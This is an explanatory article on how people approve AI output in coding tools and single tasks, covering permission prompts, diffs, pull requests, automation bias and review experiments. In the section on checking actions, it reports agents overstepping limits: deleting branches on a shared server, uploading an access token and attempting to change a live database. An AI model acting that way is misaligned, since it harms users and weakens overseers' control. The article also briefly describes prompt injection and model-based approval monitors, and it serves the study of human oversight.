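# Human review of AI output in coding assistants and single-task AI work

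## How a person approves AI output in coding tools and single-task work

In human review of AI output, a person accepts or rejects what an AI system produces before the work continues. In programming, the output may be a line of code, a set of changes to several files, or a command the system is about to run. In office work, it may be a drafted email or a label on a photograph. A gate is a point where work stops until the person answers. Coding tools have several gates, and most software teams also have their own, older than these tools, where a person reviews new code before it reaches customers.

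GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, argues in *Code review in the age of AI* that the developer who merges new code is responsible for it, even if a model wrote part of it. The developer's approval is a safeguard only if they can tell sound code from faulty code as fast as it arrives. How often people can do this has to be measured, and it depends on what they see when they decide.

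GitHub Copilot, the first widely used assistant, appeared as a preview in 2021. It completed a line or a few lines of code at a time as the programmer typed. Chat windows came next, and programmers copied whole functions from them. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, were a bigger change because they plan and carry out several steps from a single instruction. They search the project, edit files, run commands, and use the error messages to try again. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples, and Copilot gained an agent mode in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. People supervised the early agents closely. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025), agent mode stopped for approval at every tool call (running a command or using another program) unless the user turned on an experimental setting.

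The newer gates did not replace the older ones, so a programmer can now meet five of them in one afternoon.

### One request through five gates

Suppose a programmer who looks after an online shop gets a small request to make the checkout refuse discount codes past their expiry date. The request leaves out two relevant facts: under the shop's terms, a code is still valid on its expiry date, and some old loyalty codes have no expiry date.

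The programmer opens the checkout file and types the name of a new function, `isExpired`. A suggestion appears in grey after the cursor: `return code.expiresOn <= today`. Pressing Tab puts it into the file. The programmer sees the line in the place where it will go, but it has two faults that are easy to miss. The `<=` is visible and refuses codes on their final day, but only someone who knows the shop's terms would recognise that as a fault. The line would also mark every loyalty code as expired, because those codes have empty dates and JavaScript treats an empty date as zero in this comparison. Nothing on the screen shows that some dates are empty. Rejecting the suggestion takes almost no effort, because the grey text goes away if the programmer keeps typing. Ignoring a suggestion therefore rejects it, whereas at the approval steps described next, an unanswered request holds up the work.

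Now suppose the programmer gives the whole job to a coding agent and starts with a plan. In plan mode, the agent explores the project without editing it and returns an outline: add an expiry check, show the customer a message, write tests. The code doesn't exist yet, so the programmer can't tell from "add an expiry check" whether it will use `<` or `<=`. A missing step is easier to notice, and a programmer who remembers the loyalty codes can see that the outline leaves them out. To send the plan back, the programmer writes a sentence of correction and waits a few minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of requests to take a single action. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people look harder at plans, which may well be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with (scope, order, taste) than a routine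 command does.

The agent then edits the files, and the programmer reads a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds, removes or alters. Additions are usually in green and removals in red, with a few unchanged lines around them. The diff shows every changed character, but not unchanged code elsewhere that depends on the change. Say the agent put the expiry check inside an existing function that the returns page also uses to work out refunds. A customer who sends goods back after the code has expired will now get the wrong amount, and no line of the returns page appears in the diff. Rejecting the work takes more effort at this stage, because the programmer has to undo the edits, explain the problem, wait, and read a second attempt from the beginning. If one character in forty lines is wrong, many people would accept the change and fix the character by hand, which a usage log may record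 as a plain acceptance.

Next, the agent asks for permission to run the project's tests. The example prompt in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and four answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of that form, yes with a switch to automatic approval, and no. The programmer sees only the command's name. The project's configuration file defines what the command runs, so if the agent has edited that file, the same command may now do something else. The second answer may also last longer than a hurried reader expects, because Claude Code stores it for the repository (the project's folder and its history) and applies it in future sessions. A standing permission to edit files, by contrast, ends with the session. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar option for Copilot in Visual Studio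 Code, where approving a command prefix also covers the same command with other arguments.

When a person refuses a request and adds a comment, the model receives the reason and keeps working, but in the main conversation, a refusal without a comment stops the agent's turn. Either answer takes seconds. The wait is a bigger problem when the person is away from their desk, because the agent sits idle until they answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as the drawback of Claude Code's cautious default at the time, which meant nobody could start a large task and walk away.

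The last gate is the pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the shared codebase. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process. An author submits the changes, the author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, the reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept, reject or wait for another round. The reviewer typically sees the diff, a description, the discussion and the results of automated tests. The session that produced the code stays on the author's machine, so the reviewer does not know which commands ran or whether the author read the diff. If the agent wrote the tests from the same misreading of the terms, they can pass even though codes stop working a day early. A rejection at this stage means another round for two people,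 a delay, and perhaps some irritation between colleagues. The advantage of this gate over the other four is that a second person checks the changes, and a reviewer who once worked on the returns page might think of the refunds.

### The same arrangement in a single task

Much AI-assisted work outside programming consists of microtasks, small tasks with one output that a person can judge on its own. For example, a customer service clerk answering a complaint about a missing charger sees the customer's message and a drafted reply that apologizes and promises a refund within five days. The clerk can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. The clerk can check the tone and grammar by reading the draft, but must look elsewhere to find out whether the order included a charger and whether the shop pays refunds within five days. Writing a new reply takes a few minutes, which matters if the clerk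 has forty messages in the queue.

The check is even smaller when a person reviews a proposed label. A worker sees a photograph of a skin mark with the proposed label "harmless" and either presses one key to confirm it or opens a menu to pick another. A worker without medical training can see the whole photograph but cannot use what it shows to judge the label. Agreeing also takes one less keystroke than disagreeing, a difference that adds up over a thousand images.

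### Checking an output and approving an action

Reviewing a diff and answering a permission prompt both end in a yes or a no, but they require different judgements. The reviewer of a diff compares finished code with what it should be, and can still correct a mistake found later. To approve a command, a person must predict what it will do, which machine it will run on, whose access rights it will use, and whether anyone can undo its effects. GitHub's *Allowing tools* warns that a command can do anything the user's own account can do, such as deleting files, installing packages or sending data over the network.

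Those effects may not appear in the code, so a reviewer could read every line of a resulting pull request and miss them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's internal incident log. One agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted to change the structure of a live database. In one example adapted from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern and issued a delete command. The command itself may have been correct, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Whoever approved it had to know both what the user wanted and what the command would delete.

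A permission prompt is a poor place to catch a mistaken `<=`, because writing it into a file harms nobody at that moment. *Permissions and Safety*, Salesforce's documentation for its coding agent, tells users to manage file access with permission modes and to verify correctness by code review, since code that compiles can still contain logic errors. Anthropic's automatic mode uses a similar division. It allows edits inside the project folder without a safety check because people can review them later through version control, which records each change. It checks most shell commands and all web page requests before they run.

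Some steps involve two decisions. When an agent fetches a web page, the request may leak data to the site, and the page may contain a prompt injection, which is text an attacker has planted to redirect the agent. Microsoft's documentation describes an older type of session in which the user separately approves contacting the site and adding the page's text to the conversation. The drafted reply to the customer also involves two decisions, but the clerk's click both approves the wording and sends the reply, so the clerk has no later chance to catch a false promise.

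### Acceptance rate and detection rate

Two numbers describe how a gate performs. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs or requests that a person approves. The detection rate is the share of faulty or dangerous ones that the person stops. Companies can get the acceptance rate from their usage logs, but measuring the detection rate requires knowing which items were faulty, so researchers have to plant faults or recheck the work afterwards.

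Two programmers can have the same acceptance rate but different detection rates. If each answers 1,000 permission prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and rejects 30, both have an acceptance rate of 97%. A programmer whose rejections include all 10 dangerous prompts has a detection rate of 100%, while one who rejects only harmless prompts has a detection rate of zero.

The arithmetic holds in general. Let $p$ be the share of items that are faulty, $d$ the detection rate, and $f$ the share of sound items that the person rejects by mistake or out of taste. The acceptance rate is then

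$$A = 1 - pd - (1-p)f.$$

When the fault rate $p$ is 1%, going from no detection to perfect detection lowers the acceptance rate $A$ by one percentage point. Rejecting slightly more harmless requests lowers it by the same amount. So when faults are rare, the acceptance rate mostly measures how often people reject sound work and provides almost no information about safety.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so users could approve that many even if they read each one carefully. In a separate experiment that Anthropic also published, 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped a dangerous command that the researchers had planted, which is evidence against careful reading. The two figures come from different people in different settings, and the rate at which testers stopped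 the command could not have been inferred from the approval rate.

Low acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. A programmer who accepts few grey suggestions may be reviewing them carefully, or may have planned to type something else.

### What a gate needs in order to work

To stop a fault, a person must first be able to see it. A reviewer can't see the wrong refund on the returns page from the diff, or the contents of the test script from the permission prompt. The person also needs time. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, at one large software company, the median participant spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. The person also needs relevant knowledge, in this case of the shop's terms and the loyalty codes. Finally, the person must be free to refuse, which requires both the authority to refuse and few enough drawbacks to using it. A clerk with a target of twenty replies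 an hour may not be free to refuse, even with a button for it. All four conditions are necessary, since unlimited time doesn't help a reviewer who has never heard of the loyalty codes.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined this situation among industrial plant operators and pilots. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people slow or unreliable at it, then leave a person to watch the automation and step in when it fails. Watching takes skill, which fades without practice. People also struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. And if a machine is given a decision because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no independent standard by which to check it. The parallel with programming is partial, because a furnace keeps running while its operator thinks, but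 a programmer can read a diff for as long as they like. When programmers lack time to review code before approving it, the cause is workload and deadlines, which an employer can change.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when a programmer does not think about empty dates because the tests passed. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary information that was there to check, as when a programmer knows the shop's terms and still accepts `<=`. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions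 do not prevent it. They trace both automation bias and the related problem of complacency in monitoring largely to how people divide their attention. Complacency shows up most when other tasks compete for that attention, as they do for a programmer who answers prompts in the middle of other work.

Habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that a person sees repeatedly, is a different mechanism from automation bias. It can happen without any trust in the machine. Automation bias can affect even the first suggestion a person reviews, if that suggestion looks competent. Both leave an approval in the log, so they look the same there, but they call for different remedies. Showing fewer prompts should help against habituation, but it does little for a reader who trusts the one remaining diff because a capable model wrote it. Vendors have mainly addressed habituation, which they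 call approval fatigue. OpenAI's *Sandbox* presents reducing it as a benefit of letting Codex work freely inside a restricted area of the computer.

### Which gates are on by default in late 2026

Users still accept suggestions with a keypress, as they did in 2021. Plan approval is a mode the user chooses. The permission prompt has changed most, and the three main tools now have different default settings for it. The table draws on documentation from Microsoft and OpenAI, and on Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* for Claude Code.

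| Tool | Starting mode | Goes ahead without a person | Waits for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Most actions, with a second model checking the riskier ones | Actions that the user's own rules reserve for approval |
| Copilot in Visual Studio Code | Manual permissions | Common read-only commands and whatever the user has already approved | Other actions, including risky commands such as `rm`, which deletes files |
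| Codex | Default permissions | Edits and routine commands inside the project's workspace | Use of the internet and of anything outside the workspace |

Anthropic made automatic approval the current default in Claude Code during 2026. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the person. Copilot users can allow everything, or they can choose a setting that GitHub (2026) released in October, in which a language model approves clearly safe requests and leaves the others to the user. OpenAI's Codex has an optional mode, Auto-review, in which a separate agent handles requests to leave the workspace. All of these settings can vary with an employer's policy. In Visual Studio Code, however, an agent session that works in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always runs with everything allowed.

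A project's administrators decide whether another developer must approve code before it can be merged. GitHub's essay describes a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer approved the code. New GitHub repositories don't require this approval by default, so a programmer working alone can merge an agent's code without a second person reviewing it.

If a team keeps the merge gate but otherwise lets the agent run, a person reviews the work only at the end. Anthropic gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company whose research agents work overnight in auto mode and leave finished pull requests for review in the morning. A chain is a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. In the discount example, a chain would go from instruction to pull request without a person reading the plan or answering the prompts. The reviewer could still find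 the `<=` if they knew the shop's terms, but the diff would not include a command that had altered the live customer database overnight.

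## Experiments on accepting and reviewing AI-written code

Experiments can measure the detection rate, which usage logs don't record, but they are less realistic. Participants usually work for an hour or two on code that nobody will run, for a project they have never seen.

Some experiments study programmers who accept AI-written code while writing, like the shop's programmer looking at the grey `isExpired` line. Others study reviewers who receive a finished change.

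### Accepting code while writing it

Two experiments from 2022 seem to contradict each other. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people five small programming tasks in which security mattered. Two thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an assistant that ran on Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web. Two raters graded every answer.

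| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group without an assistant had 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results. When the researchers pooled the tasks and controlled for experience, access to the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the harm is likely but not firmly established.

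On every task, the assistant's users also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. Users who gave insecure answers tended to trust the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among users who gave secure answers. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open anything outside "/safedir". The assistant returned code that checked whether the path began with "/safedir". The participant accepted the code, which looked like what they had asked for, but a path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes the check and leads outside the folder.

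*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found that using an AI assistant added little security risk. The researchers gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to complete eleven functions in a shopping-list program written in C. Half had a Codex assistant that offered short completions in grey. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and recorded each security flaw.

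Their statistical question was also different. Perry and colleagues looked for any difference between the groups. Sandoval and colleagues decided in advance to tolerate a 10% increase in flaws per line of code, and tested whether the data could rule out anything worse. If $\mu_A$ is the rate in the assisted group and $\mu_C$ the rate in the control group, the hypothesis they hoped to reject was

$$\mu_A > 1.1\,\mu_C.$$

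For severe flaws, they could reject the hypothesis in code that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to in code that also passed its tests (p = 0.06). Even where they rejected it, the assistant could have caused a small harm or had a benefit. Counting flaws per line also affects the comparison, because the assisted students wrote more code. Those students left an average of 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, against 2.09 in the control group.

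Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the security flaws in the assisted group's code. Students had typed 63% of the flaws, and 36% came from the assistant's suggestions. Since students had typed 60% of the code, their own code and the suggested code had flaws at about the same rate.

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. In the Python and JavaScript tasks, security depended on knowing one thing, such as which library to use for signatures or how to keep a user's text from being run as a database command. People without an assistant had to look up the library and might see the warning in its documentation, while people with an assistant got working code and could skip the search. In the C assignment, the most common flaw was a missing check for a null pointer, which students forget with or without an assistant.

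The two studies also drew on different participants. Sandoval and colleagues recruited mainly from courses in operating systems and application security, and most of their students had written C before. Perry and colleagues required no knowledge of security, and some of their participants were working in a language they barely knew. One said they trusted the assistant with JavaScript because they were very weak in the language. Participants with a security background copied the assistant's output less often than those without one, both on the encryption task (9% of outputs against 22%) and on the database task (7% against 25%).

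The assistant did no clear harm to the same people on the C task in the table. That result is weak evidence about accepting AI-written code, because the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go and nobody copied its output directly.

The Codex models of 2022 are far behind what programmers use now, so the percentages measured with them are out of date, but whether programmers think to check their code is still a question with newer models. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers used security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption, both with and without Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure solution either way. The researchers had told participants that they would evaluate security, yet only a few considered it when dealing with Copilot, and many did not realize that their final code was insecure.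 Participants also fell short without Copilot, so the result can't be blamed on the assistant, but professional experience and a warning were not enough to make the code fully secure.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) found no significant difference in security between code written with the free and paid versions of Google's Gemini. In its online experiment, 159 developers built a login system and a personal list of websites using the free version, the paid version, or no AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combines interviews with observed coding sessions of 15 engineers, offers a reason. Assistants tended to produce code that worked but left out security measures unless the engineer asked for them. Such omissions are hard to catch by reading the code, since every line in it may be correct.

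### What checking costs the author

Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers at a large company as they used Copilot on tasks of about 20 minutes. Right afterwards, each programmer watched the recording and labelled every segment with one of twelve activities. Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity, while writing new functionality took 14%. The share spent on verification varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13 points.

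The programmers accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions they saw. Some accepted a suggestion before checking it, because they wanted to see the code in normal colours or because Copilot was delivering a function one line at a time and a single line was too little to judge. After postponing the check, they moved directly to verifying with a probability of 0.54. When a log shows that a suggestion was accepted, the programmer may therefore not have decided yet whether to keep it. This is a sensible way to write code, provided that the programmer does check it later.

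Whether reviewing AI-written code is worth the time depends on how much writing it replaces. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to measure this with developers working on their own open-source projects. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose the ones on which they could use AI. The recorded times included writing instructions, waiting, reading the output and repairing it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

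That slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR does not trust these estimates, because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so the true speedup is probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that more recent models do speed developers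 up materially. TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the same data and supports this conclusion, estimating a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

METR timed the work but did not count the faults that got through, so a faster time does not show that a developer checked the code well. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests they wrote, differed between the two conditions. Time has also become hard to measure, because a developer may do something unrelated while an agent runs.

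### How many faults reviewers find in human-written code

A reviewer of a finished change did not ask for the code or watch it being written. Determining whether AI makes this kind of review harder requires knowing how well people did it before AI.

Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. The code had two versions, each with one ordinary bug and a different security hole. One version pasted the user's text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker type commands of their own. This hole, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. The other version accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number. Both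 holes exist because the program uses what the user typed without properly checking it.

Of the 80 reviewers given code with the injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 given code with the unchecked quantity, 14 (21%) found it. About half of all reviewers found the ordinary bug, but finding it did not predict finding the security hole, so laziness probably doesn't explain the misses.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. This time, 13 of the 28 reviewers who had missed the injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity did. In total, 60 of the 146 reviewers (41%) never found the vulnerability. Several who succeeded on the second try explained that they had been reading for correctness or good practice the first time. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022)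 summarizes a later experiment in which Braz and colleagues found that instructing reviewers to focus on security could prompt them to find vulnerabilities.

So reviewers find the kinds of bugs they have learned to recognize. The `<=` in the discount function is more like the unchecked quantity than the injection, because textbooks don't warn about it and a reviewer has to work out what happens on the expiry date. The detection rate for the unchecked quantity was also low, so a low rate for AI-written code would not by itself count against AI. A fair test would compare it with the rate for human-written code.

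### Judging code that a model wrote

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, compared correct and faulty assertions generated by a model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers hope that people will be able to review a few assertions instead of a whole program, but this works only if people can tell right assertions from wrong ones.

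The paper opens with an example of how hard that can be. A function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. A model writes an assertion that looks for such a pair and adds the condition `if i != j` to avoid comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the values, not their positions in the list. If the list contains 2.0 twice, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion skips the pair and raises an error. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false.

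In the experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions, drawn from a set with one correct and one incorrect version for each function. They recognized correct assertions 74% of the time and incorrect ones 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it did not track their accuracy.

Many assistants now explain their code. Kaufman and colleagues showed some of the assertions with a comment in plain English, which could be accurate, too strict, too loose or wrong. Overall, the comments did not improve people's judgements. Poor comments cut the odds of a right judgement by about 40% compared with accurate ones, yet people who saw them were more confident than people who saw no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Ten developers who were asked to think aloud often compared the assertion with the function's description clause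 by clause. An assertion that follows the description's wording can pass this check and still be wrong about a repeated number.

The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current model would get more of them right, so fewer wrong assertions would reach a reviewer. This wouldn't obviously change how well the reviewer spots the remaining ones, which may well be subtler.

Some companies require programmers to label AI-written code, in the hope that reviewers will take more care. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this with an eye tracker. They asked 32 practitioners from 20 organizations to review four Python files, in which some passages carried a notice that a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI had written them. People had written all the code, and each passage appeared with the notice for some participants and without it for others, so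 any difference in how participants read it came from the label.

Participants looked longer at labelled code, and the difference was large on the more complex passages. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one passage of 25 lines, an increase of 60%. The length of their eye jumps did not change. Short jumps are a sign of close, line-by-line reading and long ones of skimming, so people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it in finer detail. Many said in interviews that they had been more thorough.

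Twelve of the 32 participants changed their criteria when code was labelled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more looked for clumsy style and mostly assumed the logic was correct, while those who trusted it less worked through the logic. One test manager thought that people make more logical errors than AI does, and admitted paying less attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare.

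Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but did not score who found them, so their study doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. This correlation could arise because people stare at a bug once they have noticed it.

A label can also change which code people choose. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security holes, each with two proposed repairs. Participants picked the repair they thought was better and explained why. The researchers then told them that a person had written one repair and a model the other, although models had written both, and let them choose again. The researchers randomly assigned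 whether the preferred repair was labeled as the human's or the model's, so they could separate the label's effect from ordinary changes of mind.

Participants tended to move to the repair with the human label. Some said the label was their reason, though most ignored it. Before learning of any label, they had favoured repairs that they believed were correct, that clearly showed how they fixed the vulnerability, and that looked easy to install. Prejudice against AI is a poor safeguard against automation bias, because a reviewer who rejects code because of who wrote it has not examined it any better, and will approve a faulty repair that carries a colleague's name.

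### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Many teams now also let a model comment on a pull request before a colleague opens it. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects the human reviewer. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in twelve small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience. For a third of the reviews, developers started from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review the researchers had written, which named every planted problem, but were told that a machine had produced it.

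Reviewers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether they started from scratch or from GPT-4's comments, even though those comments already covered 42% on average. So reviewers given the comments added little to them and relied on them in place of their own searching. They kept an average of 7.1 out of 8.8 comments and submitted longer reviews with more minor remarks.

This happened because, when they started from GPT-4's review, people commented close to the spots the model had pointed out. Those reviews had comments on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for the reviews that started from nothing. For example, GPT-4 missed a planted error that made a number converter use base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. A reviewer who goes from one of the model's comments to the next has no particular reason to stop at that line.

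The equal medians do not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm from GPT-4's review. In the researchers' statistical model, the review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a given problem, but the standard error implies a range from about half the odds to about double. The evidence that reviewers' attention narrowed is more direct than the evidence on how many problems they found.

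When the review listed every planted problem, reviewers kept nearly all of it and usually reported all of the problems. They took no less time than people who started without a review, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. GPT-4 is old by now, and a team using a stronger model might get closer to this result. The quality of the review would then depend mostly on the model, and the human reviewer would mainly confirm what it found. The team would still need someone to search the rest of the code for problems the model missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has submitted their own, which keeps the two searches independent but doesn't save the reviewer any time.

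### Learning to check while relying on an assistant

All these experiments take the reviewer's skill as given, but people who learn less because an assistant does the work may later be unable to judge what it produces. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether using an assistant reduces learning. In their randomized trial, developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did worse afterwards on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors, and on average they had not finished significantly faster. People who delegated the coding learned little, while some who stayed engaged, for example by asking questions about the ideas behind the code, learned about as well as people without AI.

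Reading code and finding errors are most of what a reviewer does, so the loss affects the skills that review requires. The result also applies beyond beginners. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people who already have a capability from people who are still forming it, based on the subject at hand rather than seniority. A professional with twenty years' experience is a learner again when working with an unfamiliar library. The paper also distinguishes performance, which is what a person can do during practice, from learning, which is what remains after a delay and in new conditions. An assistant can raise performance while reducing learning, because some of the effort it removes would have produced learning.

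The trial shows only that people acquired less of a new skill over a short period. Bainbridge worried that plant operators' existing skills would fade from lack of use, and testing that in programmers would take months or years.

### From an hour's task to a working day

The experiments are much more reliable for comparing two conditions than for estimating how many faults reviewers catch at work. One reason is that faults can be more common in an experiment than in daily work. Half of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used were wrong. If only 5% were wrong in daily work, and people judged them exactly as they did in the experiment, a reviewer of 1,000 assertions would reject about 25 of the 50 wrong ones and 247 (26%) of the 950 correct ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall from 5% before review to 3.5% among those accepted, and ten out of every eleven rejections would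 be mistaken.

Reviewers whose objections are nearly always wrong will object less often, and will then miss more faults. The detection rate of 49% could therefore be too high for a setting where faults are rare. On the other hand, programmers at work can run the code, ask the author what an odd line is for, or finish the review the next morning, which most of these experiments did not allow. The reviewer who maintains the shop's returns page also knows about the refunds, and recruits to an experiment lack that kind of knowledge. Braz and colleagues note that higher stakes make people more attentive.

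The review tasks in these experiments were also small. Changes ranged from one line to a few hundred lines, and each person judged between one and ten of them. Such short sessions can't show how attention declines over a day of reviewing agent-written pull requests. Kaufman and colleagues chose ten assertions because people in their pilot study began to lose attention after that.

Evidence from firms has the opposite weakness, because it covers real work but includes no list of the real faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that authors at one company were not disproportionately busy with fixes after merging AI-labelled pull requests, but the researchers could match fixes to pull requests only by author and project, not by code. An experiment could connect the two kinds of evidence by planting faults in large agent-written changes and giving them to the project's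 maintainers over a period of weeks. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) was still calling for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' fatigue, automation bias and skill.

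## Experiments on checking AI output in single tasks outside programming

Researchers studied how to check large amounts of cheap work of uneven quality done by people before language models could produce such work. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, anyone could post a microtask and pay a stranger a few cents to do it. Buyers could not tell in advance who would be careful, so some researchers built checking into the task.

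### Find-Fix-Verify

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. As a rule of thumb, about 30% of what workers returned on open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as correcting one spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, such as replacing one adjective with ten. Workers also introduced mistakes, including an edit that wrongly called the novel *Of Mice and Men* a film.

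Find-Fix-Verify divides the job into three steps. To shorten a paragraph, the system first asks ten workers to mark places that could be cut (Find), and keeps any place that at least 20% of them marked. Five workers then rewrite each place (Fix). They can read the whole paragraph but edit only the marked part. Finally, five new workers point out rewrites with bad grammar or a changed meaning (Verify), and the system removes those by majority vote.

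The system separates finding mistakes from fixing them because a worker who could choose what to fix would pick the easiest mistake and leave the rest. It also limits what workers can edit, to keep overeager ones from changing too much, and uses a vote to catch new errors.

Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical, and the voters removed 19 of these (51%). They also removed 15 of the 89 grammatical cuts, although some of those may have changed the meaning. The vote lowered the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% to 20%. In a separate proofreading test, workers found 33 of 49 errors and fixed 29 of them. Each of the other four was next to a more obvious error, and workers corrected only that one. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average, including $0.38 for the vote.

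Several Find workers read the text independently, before anyone had proposed a change. Both protections are lost when a model writes the draft and one person approves it.

### Labels that a model proposes first

Social scientists often label interview passages by theme, and a model can suggest labels for a person to confirm. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether these suggestions shift people's answers towards the model's. The study included 410 online workers. Its main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels and five workers per excerpt. Some workers had no help, while others saw labels from GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted in the form.

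Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When workers could see the proposed labels, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels were displayed. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4's labels rose from 8% without help to 38% with the highlighted options. Workers without help spent 54 seconds on an excerpt, and those who saw GPT-4's labels spent 66 to 79 seconds, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the labels were. The workers who saw the labels felt more confident in their answers.

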